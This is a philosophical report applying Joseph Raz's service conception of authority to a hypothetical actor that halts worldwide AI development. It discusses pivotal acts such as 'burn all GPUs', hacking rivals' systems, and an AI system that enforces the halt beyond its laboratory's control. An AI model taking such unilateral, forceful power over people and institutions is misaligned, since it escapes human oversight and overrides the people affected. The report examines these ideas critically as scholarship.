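# The service conception of authority applied to an actor that halts dangerous AI development

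## The actor that would halt dangerous AI development and the question of its authority

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, developed the service conception of authority, a theory of when one agent has the right to tell another what to do. On his view, an authority is legitimate when the people under it act better on reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, ship captains already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid them more reliably by taking the berths a harbour master assigns than by choosing their own. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes his subject as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another". He grants that many readers found the account implausible, and that it may seem too thin because it relies on so few ideas.

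Most discussion of legitimate authority concerns states and their laws. Writers on AI safety have described a more unusual candidate, which this report calls the halting actor: a laboratory, a coalition of states or an AI system that stops every developer in the world from doing dangerous AI work, by force if necessary. Raz did not write about such an actor, and people who debate whether anyone should halt AI development seldom ask whether developers would have a duty to obey. Applying his theory to this case is therefore mostly new work, which uses premises from Raz and his critics to reach conclusions about AI that they did not draw.

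### Pivotal acts

The idea of a halting actor comes from a debate about the pivotal act, the term in AI safety writing for one decisive action that ends the period in which AI development could cause catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known statement of the pivotal act idea. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual work, will kill everyone.

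Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is necessary because the technology will spread. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors refrain together, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. The danger also remains if a careful developer builds only a weak, harmless system, because a less careful competitor will build a stronger one. He concludes that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large enough to stop the rest.

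His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI systems. He does not recommend this but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the task takes. He says he chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable to discuss. He also denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", one that would stop all other projects but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. An AI that could destroy the world's GPUs could also do enormous harm if its builders had got its goals wrong.

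The term predates that list. Earlier the same year, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), after hearing dozens of people say that the first laboratory with safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. By "forcibly" he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking into competitors' systems to destroy data, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means, and demonstrating such powers as a threat in bargaining.

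Critch accepts the premises of the argument he attacks, that AGI could cause human extinction and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denies that the first successful laboratory should therefore build weapons against its rivals' hardware. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who can then help bring in regulation, so it need not do everything itself.

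Critch adds that merely intending to do this causes harm. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Outsiders stop trusting the laboratory, its staff begin to suspect one another of wavering, and if it ever gets the technology, it will be under pressure to use it hastily. Other laboratories hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have tools for disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

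John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory ideas. He argued that a ban on dangerous AI would be even harder, because people know what a plague looks like, while AI's central problems are hard to notice. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude over a joint one, even after accounting for hostile reactions. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that must precede it. Wentworth has a point that Critch lists the drawbacks of one route without comparing it with the other. But Wentworth gives no calculation for his own estimate, and another commenter remarked that he had not seen anyone work out how the considerations balance.

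In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch defines a pivotal act as one taken by a single agent-like entity (a person, an institution or an AI system). He calls it a pivotal process when many states and companies bring about the same change in pieces. His example is a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while various governments install them. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence countries that refused would face. He said that a plan sounds less frightening when its author leaves it vague, and that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are.

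Some critics doubt the idea of pivotal acts because single heroic acts do not settle complex situations and history contains no pivotal act. One reply, in a comment under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, is that such rules of thumb are too general to alert anyone to an exception, and that AGI is new enough to be one. The reply is fair, but it gives no evidence that any particular pivotal act would work.

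The objection most relevant to authority is that no small group should have so much control over the future. Defenders of pivotal acts often agree that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but they argue that since none exists, the task falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. They think that group should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions about the future to some healthier process, without building in its own values.

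If they are right, the group is permitted to act, and perhaps required to, but it doesn't follow that anyone must obey it. The only strong swimmer on a beach may have a duty to rescue a drowning child, but it takes a further argument to show that the other bathers must do as the swimmer says. Critch's objections don't settle the question of authority either. He shows what might go wrong when a laboratory plans to stop its rivals, but a laboratory that somehow avoided all those harms could still lack any right to command its rivals.

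### The halt order

Suppose the halting actor directs every developer in the world not to train any AI system with more than a set amount of computation for five years. Developers may still run their existing systems and train new ones below that limit. The actor claims the right to give this order and expects developers to comply because it gave the order. It also monitors large data centres. If a developer ignores a warning, the actor breaks into the developer's systems or disables its chips, without injuring anyone.

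The actor that issues the halt order could be a laboratory with a lead over its competitors, a coalition of states acting through a treaty, or an AI system. If an AI system is involved, it can be unclear who holds the power. Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests as a rough test that one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could do otherwise, and is not under a third party's effective control. By this test, if a laboratory effectively controls the AI that enforces the halt order, the laboratory is the halting actor. If the AI follows what it has itself learned, and works at a speed and scale beyond the laboratory's control, the AI may hold the power. Lazar adds that a system does not have to be conscious or a moral agent to hold power.

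A pivotal process, as Critch describes it, may have no single actor that halts dangerous AI development. If ten states each forbid large training runs on their own territory, they issue ten separate orders, and each developer has to ask whether the state it is in has authority over it. A coalition counts as one halting actor only if it issues one order in its own name.

Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. The power to order a halt is high in degree, because an order would severely affect a company whose business depends on training ever larger systems. But its scope is narrow, since the order would leave the rest of the company's conduct alone. The power is also extremely concentrated, because one actor holds it over every developer.

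### Orders, advice and force

Some power over people works without telling them what to do. In Lazar's example, Alice wants corporate secrets from Bob, who works for a competing firm. She can threaten to have his arm broken, which removes his option of staying silent unharmed. She can hack his computer so that it uploads his emails to a server she can read, which makes his willingness irrelevant. Or she can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, and so change what he believes and wants.

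The hacking resembles what Lazar, following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, calls technological management, which makes conduct impossible instead of penalising it. Someone who burned every GPU on Earth without warning would exercise immense power over developers but would give them no order to obey or disobey. Raz's test therefore does not apply, and Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is not an exercise of authority. It still raises many other moral questions, including about the destruction of property and the risk of disaster.

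The actor may find it hard to stop there. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argued that, the day after, every government would treat the laboratory as an enemy and countries would rebuild the chip factories. To make the halt last, he said, the team would have to become something like a world government. Another commenter imagined nanomachines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. The first replied that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Neither had a worked-out plan. But if the first commenter is even roughly right, an actor that wants five years of compliance will have to direct people as well as break machines. The question of its authority arises once it claims that those people must obey.

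A halt order also differs from advice. Philosophers call someone a theoretical authority when that person's word gives others a reason to believe something, and a practical authority when it gives them a reason to act. A halting actor might publish its finding that training runs above a certain size carry a serious risk of catastrophe. A developer who trusts the finding weighs it with the other evidence and decides what to do. A halt order is meant to settle that decision for the developer. Expertise alone may not give anyone the power to do this, since a research group can deserve belief about AI risk without having the right to command any company. Superior knowledge is not always necessary either. A harbour master may understand ships less well than the captains do and still prevent collisions by giving them instructions.

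*A Few Words on Authority* recounts a standard criticism that Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who described laws as commands backed by threats, cannot explain how obeying a law differs from obeying a gunman. The gunman relies on fear and creates no obligation, whereas legal rules rely on respect for authority. If a halting actor only told developers to stop or lose their data centres, it would have naked power like the gunman's. If it also claimed a right to rule them, it would have de facto authority, whether or not the claim was true. It would have legitimate authority only if it had that right. Developers might all comply in each of these cases, so widespread compliance does not prove legitimacy.

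The right to command also differs from a permission to use force. In *What is the Problem with Authority*, David Owens treats a command as the exercise of a normative power to change people's reasons for action by declaration. He argues that whoever has this power typically also has the right to enforce their commands. Command and coercion both demand obedience, and both threaten a person's liberty to take responsibility for what they do. A justification of commands that overcomes this threat therefore removes a crucial objection to enforcing them.

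Being entitled to stop someone does not give an actor authority over them. A guest at a party may be entitled to take a drunk driver's car keys, but the driver does not come under the guest's orders. The driver already had a duty not to drive. Similarly, the halting actor might be morally free to disable a dangerous data centre even if nobody had a duty to obey its directives. A developer that moved its chips out of reach might still act wrongly, because the training is dangerous, but it would not be defying an authority.

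### The question for a developer

Whether a developer has a duty to obey the actor's halt order is a narrower question than whether it should stop. The developer might have good reason to stop because its next system is dangerous, because the actor's findings have persuaded it, or because it would lose its hardware if it continued. None of these reasons depends on the actor having a right to command.

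The hard case is a developer whose engineers have examined their evidence, believe the next training run is safe, and are confident they could hide it. Neither fear of being caught nor their own judgement of the danger gives them a reason to stop. If they are still obliged to stop because the actor has ordered it, the order has authority over them.

Raz's conditions for legitimate authority, together with his critics' objections, give a series of checks for deciding this:

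1. Does the actor issue a directive and claim a right to obedience, or does it only disable hardware?
2. Does it judge the dangers of AI better than the developers it commands?
3. If its judgement is no better than theirs, does the order still help them by ending a race that they cannot end separately?
4. For which developers, and on which matters, do those answers hold? An actor might know far more than a careless start-up and less than a laboratory with a strong safety team.
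5. Is the training of very large systems a matter on which acting rightly counts for more than deciding for oneself?
6. Does the actor need the developers' consent, or some other relation to them, before it may command them?
7. Does reasonable disagreement about the size of the risk defeat its claim, even if its own estimate is correct?
8. Can a developer find out that the actor passes these checks, and what evidence could show it before the five years begin?

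## Raz's conditions for legitimate authority

Raz set out most of the service conception in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised parts of it in his 2006 article. He wanted to solve two problems that arise whenever one person claims a right to tell another what to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes one as theoretical and the other as moral.

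The theoretical problem is how one person's say-so can create a duty. Before the halt order, a developer may have good reason to be careful, but it has no duty to keep its training runs below one particular limit for exactly five years. If the actor has authority, the order alone creates that duty. Raz calls the reason a directive gives "content-independent" because, within certain limits, the same say-so would have been a reason to do something different, or even the opposite. For example, if the actor had chosen four years instead of five, the duty would last four years.

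The moral problem is how a person who can weigh reasons and act on their own conclusions could have a duty to submit to someone else's will.

Raz answers the theoretical problem by saying that one person has authority over another if, and only if, there are sufficient reasons for the second to be subject to duties at the first one's say-so. Similarly, someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty just by speaking, because people have good reason to want a way of binding themselves. But as Placani points out, this answer does not show that anyone ever has sufficient reasons to be under another person's authority. Raz needs further conditions to show when they do.

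Raz replies to the moral problem by arguing that following an authority can be a way of using one's own reason. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes him as calling authority "not a denial of people's capacity for rational action" but a method of achieving what that capacity is for. Someone who relies on a map or a doctor's advice has used their own judgement in deciding to rely on it. Raz thinks a person can wisely conclude that on some questions they would do best to follow someone else. He therefore rejects the assumption, made by philosophical anarchists who think no authority is compatible with autonomy, that an autonomous person must decide every question on its merits.

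### Reasons the subject already has

How Raz's conditions apply depends largely on what counts as a reason the subject already has. According to Kirby, Raz assumes that reasons are facts and generally do not depend on what the person believes, and that all reasons for action come from what is valuable, including other people's interests.

Suppose a developer's engineers sincerely believe that their next system is safe, but it would in fact escape their control and kill people. On Raz's view, they have a strong reason not to train it, even though they are unaware of that reason. They would have the same reason if they knew about the danger and did not care. The halting actor therefore serves the developer, in Raz's sense, if it helps the developer avoid doing what it has most reason not to do, even if this doesn't increase the developer's profits or give the developer anything it wants.

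The dependence thesis concerns how an authority should use its power. Its standard statement, in *The Morality of Freedom*, is that directives should be "based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". Raz gives the example of an arbitrator asked to decide a dispute that two people cannot settle. The arbitrator should decide on the reasons that bear on the dispute, such as what each person agreed to and what each has lost, and should ignore the arbitrator's own interests.

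An authority may follow these reasons indirectly. Placani notes that Raz lets authorities consider things like the needs of a bureaucracy, provided that they act primarily for reasons their subjects have. For example, a halting actor might set its limit on computation at a figure that inspectors can measure easily. Developers already had reason to want any limit to be easy to check, since each would be safer if the others kept to it, even though they had no earlier reason to care about that particular figure.

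The dependence thesis allows that a directive can bind even when the authority has weighed the reasons incorrectly. Raz says that authorities would be pointless if their decisions bound people only when they were right. The two people in the dispute would have to decide for themselves who was right before they knew whether the arbitrator's decision bound them, and they went to the arbitrator because they could not agree on that.

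Scholars differ on whether the dependence thesis is a condition of legitimacy. Kirby treats it as one, so a command must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons. Placani lists only the normal justification condition and the independence condition, and treats the dependence thesis as a separate part of the theory. The difference could matter if a laboratory ordered a halt to protect its lead over its rivals, and developers happened to act better by following the order. The order would lack authority on Kirby's reading, because the laboratory never tried to weigh the other developers' reasons, but it could still bind them on Placani's, although the laboratory would be misusing its position. Even then, the motive would be evidence against the laboratory's authority, since an actor protecting its lead is less likely to set the limit in the right place or lift it at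 the right time.

### The normal justification condition

An authority meets the normal justification condition when trying to follow its directives would help a subject conform better to the reasons that apply to them independently of those directives. If reasons created by the directives also counted, every authority would meet the condition, because obeying a directive always conforms to the reason it creates.

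Placani reports Raz's two main statements of the condition, which differ in wording. In 1986, Raz compared a subject who accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them with one who tries to follow the underlying reasons directly, and he used the term "complying" with reasons. In 2006, he compared a subject who intends to be guided by the directives with one who does not, and he used the term "conforming" to reasons.

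The change from complying to conforming is substantive. Kirby explains that a person conforms to a reason by doing what it requires, whatever their motive, and complies with it if they also understand the reason and act because of it. Someone who repays a loan only because the lender has threatened to sue conforms to their reason to repay but does not comply with it. An authority mainly helps people conform to reasons. If the developer stops training because the actor has told it to, it avoids the danger, even if it never understood what the danger was.

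Kirby points out that people can conform to reason simply because they fear punishment or have been manipulated. A sufficiently frightening actor could therefore make developers conform to their reasons without having any authority. His solution is that Raz is concerned with people who follow directives intending to conform better to reason. The 2006 wording supports him, because it concerns what happens when a subject intends to be guided by the authority.

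That wording makes the normal justification condition seem hard to meet for a halting actor with perfect enforcement. Suppose the actor disables any developer's chips within seconds of a forbidden run starting. No developer will then complete a dangerous run, so intending to follow the order makes very little difference to how well a developer conforms to its reason to avoid the danger. The enforcement of the halt order is less perfect than that, since some developers could probably hide their chips, so willing obedience does make a difference. In general, the better an actor is at making disobedience impossible, the less it needs authority, and the less the condition supports its claim to have any.

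The condition is also comparative. An authority can make many mistakes and still meet it, provided that the subject would make more or worse ones alone. Being right is not enough to meet it, because a cautious developer gains nothing by following the actor if the developer would have stayed below the limit for good reasons of its own and would have judged future cases just as well. Raz therefore thinks that authority is usually piecemeal, holding over some people and some matters but not others. In *The Morality of Freedom* he suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most other people are.

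### Five ways to meet the condition

The normal justification condition leaves open why someone would do better by following an authority. *The Morality of Freedom* includes a list of the five most common reasons:

1. The authority is wiser, and so is better able to work out what the subject should do.
2. It has a steadier will, and bias, weakness, haste, temptation or pressure is less likely to lead it astray.
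3. The subject would defeat their own purpose by aiming directly at what they have reason to do, and their best indirect strategy is to follow the authority.
4. Deciding for oneself causes anxiety or exhaustion, or costs time and resources, and the subject can avoid this by following the authority without losing much.
5. The authority is in a better position to achieve something that the subject has reason to achieve but cannot achieve alone, provided that people acknowledge its legitimacy.

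Two of Raz's examples, the regulation of medicines and the law of the road, show how different these reasons can be. A patient has reason to take medicines that work and to avoid ones that do harm. Few patients could run a clinical trial or read its results critically, so they do better by keeping to what a competent regulator has approved. The case for following the regulator rests mainly on the first reason on the list, its greater knowledge, and partly on the fourth, the time it saves, since even a patient who could check every medicine would have little time for anything else.

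Road law relies much more on the fifth reason. Drivers have reason to avoid collisions, and they can do so only if they all keep to the same side of the road. No driver can bring this about alone, and the authority that chooses a side, like the harbour master, needs no special expertise. The first two reasons also apply to speed limits, because a traffic authority has accident figures that most drivers have never seen, and its judgment isn't distorted by being in a hurry, as a driver's can be.

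All five reasons could apply to a halting actor. It might understand the danger better than developers do. It might have no investors pressing it for a new product, whereas a laboratory's managers may find it hard to judge a system fairly when their company's future depends on releasing it. A developer that tries to make AI safe by building the most advanced system first might speed up the race that makes AI dangerous, which would be an example of the third reason. A small company might be unable to afford a proper safety assessment of each large run. And if each developer has reason to stop only when its rivals do, an actor whose order they all follow could achieve a halt that no developer could achieve alone.

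These claims need separate evidence, because an actor that knows a great deal about AI may still have no prospect of getting rival companies to stop together.

### The independence condition

Raz's independence condition limits legitimate authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. He adds it because, under the normal justification condition alone, a matchmaker who chose better spouses than people chose for themselves would have authority over whom they married.

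Kirby connects this condition with the value Raz places on personal autonomy. For Raz, autonomous people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose, and some of the value of these depends on their having chosen them. A person can therefore have a reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better.

People often lose very little by letting an authority decide for them. In one of Placani's examples, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, so the condition is easily met. It might not be met for a member for whom making that decision was an important exercise of autonomy. The answer can also vary within one subject, such as the regulation of medicines. Hardly anyone finds it valuable to work out for themselves whether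 a pill contains a dangerous impurity, but it can matter enormously to a dying patient that they, rather than a better-informed official, decide whether to have another round of treatment.

### Pre-emption and exclusionary reasons

The two conditions determine when someone has authority, and pre-emption describes what an authority's directives do. In Raz's account, a binding directive is a reason to do what it requires. It also replaces the opposing reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, so the subject doesn't weigh the directive against them.

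Raz explains the replacement using exclusionary reasons. He defines an exclusionary reason as "a second order reason to refrain from acting for some reason". A first-order reason counts for or against doing something, while a second-order reason is about which reasons to act on. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore traces the idea to Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and notes that Raz later said the book's only novel thesis was that exclusionary reasons are widely used.

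In one of that book's examples, a woman called Ann is looking for somewhere to invest her money. Late one evening a friend offers her an investment that she must accept or refuse before midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her own judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her view of the investment's merits at all. She doesn't think the investment is bad, and she hasn't weighed its merits against her tiredness, which has nothing to do with how much money the investment would make.

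A binding directive gives the subject a first-order reason to do as the authority says and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against doing so. Raz calls this combination a protected reason, and he thinks duties in general have this structure. When an exclusionary reason conflicts with a first-order reason within its scope, it prevails "not by weight but by kind" (Raz, quoted in Placani). It has no effect on reasons outside its scope, even trivial ones.

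Suppose the halt order is binding, and the actor had to weigh the profits developers would lose, the medical discoveries that larger systems might bring, and the chance that a given run would be safe. A developer may not start a forbidden run for any of these reasons, however important they are. Its reasons about matters the order does not cover, such as how much to charge for its existing systems, are as strong as before. Kirby notes Raz's clarification that exclusionary reasons do not rule out acting for reasons that support the directive, so a developer that stops purely because it fears the danger has done nothing wrong.

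Raz's pre-emption thesis applies to what people do and leaves them free to form their own opinions. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, describes it as the claim that directives purport to replace the subject's judgements about what to do, which is accurate if it refers to the judgements people act on. Under a legitimate halt order, a developer's engineers could keep studying the risk, conclude that the actor had overestimated it, publish their results and ask the actor to raise the limit, but they could not start the run.

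Exclusionary reasons are among the most disputed parts of Raz's work. Placani reports that some philosophers deny that any valid ones exist, and others consider the concept incoherent. It is strange to admit that a reason is good and then refuse to act on it. A critic might say that a subject should instead weigh the directive as a very strong reason alongside all the others.

Raz replies partly that this would count some reasons twice. If the actor already considered developers' lost profits when it chose the limit, a developer that weighs the same profits against the order gives them too much influence. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the subject must exclude the reasons completely. A careful enough subject could estimate how far the actor had already allowed for them, and adjust. Raz's stronger argument is about how often people who do this would get the right answer.

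### Why deferring can beat weighing

Suppose a subject knows it makes more mistakes than an authority on a certain kind of question. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that the subject does better to defer each time than to form its own view and give the authority's view extra weight. Under the second policy, the subject would sometimes overrule the authority. It would then make mistakes at its own higher rate, while being right only as often as the authority in the cases where it follows.

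In a hypothetical example, a developer and a halting actor each judge, yes or no, whether each training run in a series is safe enough to go ahead. The actor is right 90% of the time and the developer 70%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the actor is no more likely to be wrong about a run when the developer is wrong about it.

| | Actor right | Actor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer right** | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
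| **Developer wrong** | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |

The actor and the developer disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 27% + 7% = 34% of cases. The actor is right in about 79% of these disagreements (27 out of 34), and the developer in the other 21%. When they agree, it doesn't matter whose judgement the developer follows.

A developer that always defers to the actor does the right thing 90% of the time, compared with 70% if it always trusts itself. If it overrules the actor in half of their disagreements, and is no better than chance at picking the ones in which the actor is wrong, it does the right thing 80% of the time. Each time it overrules the actor, it feels that it has a good argument, and about one time in five it does, but it would still do better by always deferring.

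This result depends on the developer having no way to tell in which disagreements it is likely to be right. Suppose that in 30% of cases the developer has run unusually thorough tests and is right 98% of the time. In the other 70% it is right only 58% of the time, so it is still right in 70% of cases overall. If the actor is right 90% of the time in both groups, the developer should trust itself in the first group and defer in the second. It will then do the right thing in 92.4% of cases, more than either manages alone.

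Raz can accept this. He says that if a subject has information showing that the authority is better only in some areas, it may have no authority over that subject in the rest. The developer would be bound by the actor's judgement on most runs, but not on those the developer had tested thoroughly. It would need a reliable way to recognise those runs. If it were right in only 80% of the cases where it felt sure of itself, trusting itself in those cases would lower its score to 87%, below what it would get by always deferring. And a company that wants to train a larger system is likely to feel sure of itself too often.

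Combining judgements can also help when there are several subjects. If three developers are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and all three disagree with the actor, they are more likely to be right than it is, by about 59% to 41%. With only two developers, the actor would still be more likely to be right. Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because they use similar tests and are under similar commercial pressure, so the agreement of three developers who have all missed the same danger is little more evidence than the judgement of one.

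Some questions also have more than two possible answers, such as how large a training run can safely be. If the actor and a developer each estimate this limit, and their errors are independent and unbiased, a suitably weighted average will usually be more accurate than the actor's estimate alone, even if the actor is the better judge. A developer that ignores its own estimate then wastes information. This is a reason for the actor to collect developers' estimates before it sets the limit. It is a weaker reason to let each developer adjust the limit afterwards, because limits that differ between companies would not stop a race.

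Counting right answers also leaves out how serious each mistake is. The normal justification condition concerns how well the subject conforms to its reasons, and some reasons matter much more than others. An actor that was right less often than a developer could still meet the condition if its mistakes were mostly needless delays and the developer's were catastrophes, while one that was right more often could fail to meet it if its rare mistakes were terrible.

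### Clear mistakes

Even a good authority sometimes gives a bad directive, and it seems absurd that people should have to follow one that is obviously wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz replies by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. He imagines someone adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one number has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though it may be off by less than one. But a total could be off by several thousand and nobody would notice without redoing the whole sum.

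Raz takes no position on whether clear mistakes release people from an authority's directives. He argues that pre-emption could survive such an exception, because a subject can notice a clear mistake without working through the reasons the authority considered. An exception for great mistakes would be different, because a subject would have to go through those reasons to find out whether the authority had made one, and would lose the benefit of having an authority.

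Suppose the halting actor publishes a limit with three zeros missing, so that its order bans training runs a student could do on a laptop. Any developer can see the mistake and could ignore the printed figure without deciding whether the actor is right about the risk from AI. Suppose another developer believes the actor has overestimated the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. If the developer is right, this is a much greater mistake, but nobody could show it without redoing the analysis. An exception for clear mistakes would not help this developer, who has to stop if the actor has authority on the question.

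### Whether the conditions are complete

According to Placani, Raz wrote in 2010 that meeting both conditions is not always sufficient for legitimate authority, and that other moral considerations may have to be taken into account. So even if a halting actor judged the risks better than every developer, on a matter where good judgement counts for more than independence, its order might still lack authority.

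Critics have suggested what the missing considerations might be. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification condition does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Consent is another candidate, though Raz gives it only a small role. According to Kirby, Raz thinks consent or respect can tip the balance for an authority that falls just short of his conditions, but generally cannot justify one that falls further short. In 2006 Raz also wrote that an authority must be knowable to its subjects, and scholars disagree about whether this adds a condition.

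## Testing whether the actor judges AI danger better than those it commands

A halting actor could claim to meet the normal justification condition by getting rivals to stop together, but its most natural claim is that it judges AI danger better than the developers it commands. To test that claim, we need to know what reasons developers already have, how often each side would misjudge those reasons, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

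### The reasons developers already have

A developer's strongest reason to stop is its duty not to endanger other people. It can breach this duty without harming anyone, just as someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit endangers people even if he hits nobody. A developer may therefore have some reason not to start a run that it cannot show to be safe, even if the run would turn out well.

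An AI system that obeys its builders can still be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI development carries several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would remove only one of them. People could misuse an obedient system. Competition could also lead people to give AI systems more and more power until humans lost control of society, even if each system did what its user wanted. A developer whose tests show only that its system is obedient may therefore still have reason to stop.

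Duties to staff and investors usually count in favour of continuing. Engineers depend on their salaries, and investors may have put in money on the understanding that the company would train larger systems. But an AI company doesn't owe its investors the profits of a training run that endangers the public, just as a haulage company doesn't owe its investors the money it could save by leaving its lorries' brakes unrepaired. If the run is safe, though, these duties count in full, and stopping it is a loss to staff and investors.

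The good that AI systems could do also counts. Suppose a larger system would help researchers find a treatment two years earlier for a disease that kills 50,000 people a year. Stopping the run would then lead to 100,000 more deaths. Because Raz thinks other people's interests give us reasons, these patients count even if the developer would earn nothing from the treatment. But only the benefits that the halt would delay count against it. The treatment would not be one of them if researchers could find it just as quickly with the smaller systems the order allows.

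Not every developer is a company, and the balance of reasons differs between them:

| Developer | Main reasons to stop | Main reasons to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Duty not to endanger others | Duties to staff and investors; benefits to users and patients |
| State laboratory | Duty not to endanger others; duty to protect citizens from an AI catastrophe | Duty to protect citizens from rival states; public benefits |
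| University group | Duty not to endanger others, including by publishing dangerous methods | Value of knowledge; duties to students; benefits to patients |

Self-interest alone may give a state enough reason to halt dangerous AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose between racing and pausing. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state does best by pausing even if its rival keeps racing. A halt order would then require what the state already had selfish reason to do. On Raz's view, the interests of people in other countries count too, so a state might have most reason to stop at a lower level of risk than the model implies.

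A developer that doesn't believe in the danger of its project still has a reason to stop. In *Reasons*, a paper drafted in 2007, Raz distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from explanatory reasons, which account for why something happened. The developer's disbelief explains why it went ahead, but the danger is still a normative reason to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports that philosophers tend to agree that normative reasons are facts, but perspectivists think a fact affects what you ought to do only if it falls within your perspective, for example because you know it or could know it. In an example from Judith Thomson, you come home and flip a light switch, which by an unforeseeable coincidence causes a flash of lightning next door that badly burns your neighbour. Many people find it hard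 to accept that you ought to have left the switch alone.

Perspectivism would excuse a developer only if the danger were similarly hidden, and a halting actor that publishes good evidence reveals the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests a way to accept both verdicts. When you ask for advice, you may be trying to discover what you ought to do given all the facts, while what you ought to do given your beliefs has more to do with whether you deserve blame. The normal justification condition is more like the case of advice, because it concerns how well people conform to the reasons they really have. A developer that sincerely denies the danger might be blameless and still do better by following the actor.

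This gives the actor's opinion no special status. If the danger is imaginary, the actor is the one relying on a reason that doesn't exist, and its order only delays the benefits of AI.

### Comparing mistakes

Whoever judges a training run can err by missing a danger or by stopping the run needlessly. As an invented example, suppose developers plan 1,000 large runs, of which 100 are dangerous, meaning that they would produce systems that do serious harm. Left to themselves, developers miss 20% of the dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. The actor misses 5% of the dangerous runs but wrongly stops 30% of the safe ones.

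| | Dangerous runs missed (out of 100) | Safe runs stopped (out of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers decide** | 20 | 90 |
| **Actor decides** | 5 | 270 |
| **Effect of following the actor** | 15 fewer | 180 more |

Following the actor prevents 15 disasters but adds 180 needless stops, or 12 for each disaster prevented. Following it is therefore better only if a missed danger is more than 12 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop leads to 1,000 deaths by delaying medical treatments, for example, a missed danger would have to lead to more than 12,000. The actor could meet the normal justification condition even though it makes 275 mistakes and the developers make only 110.

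The break-even figure comes from a short formula:

(safe runs ÷ dangerous runs) × (extra share of safe runs the actor stops ÷ extra share of dangerous runs the actor catches)

Here the break-even figure is 9 × (0.20 ÷ 0.15) = 12. If only one run in a hundred is dangerous and everyone's tests are as good as before, there are 99 safe runs for each dangerous one, and the figure rises to 99 × (0.20 ÷ 0.15) = 132. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, it is over 13,000. The result depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are, and expert forecasts of AI risk differ widely on that, so two people could agree about how good the actor's tests are and still disagree about whether developers should follow it.

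Whether following the actor is better also depends on how bad the danger is. If a missed danger would kill all eight billion people alive and a needless stop would lead to 1,000 deaths, following the actor would be better even if only one run in five million were dangerous. But nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, and a halt might carry its own small chance of catastrophe, for instance if a country went to war to resist it. A tiny chance of extinction is therefore weak grounds for an order, even though the actor could cite one in defense of almost any order. The comparison is more useful when the danger is common enough for people to have some evidence of its frequency.

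The halt order is also cruder than a judgement about each run, because it depends only on the run's size. The actor's figures could still apply to the order if 95% of dangerous runs exceeded the limit and only 30% of safe ones did. But if size were unrelated to danger, a limit low enough to catch 95% of dangerous runs would also catch 95% of safe ones. The order would then prevent the same 15 disasters but cause 765 needless stops, and the break-even figure would be 51. So an actor could be an excellent judge of AI danger in general and still give an order that developers would do better to ignore.

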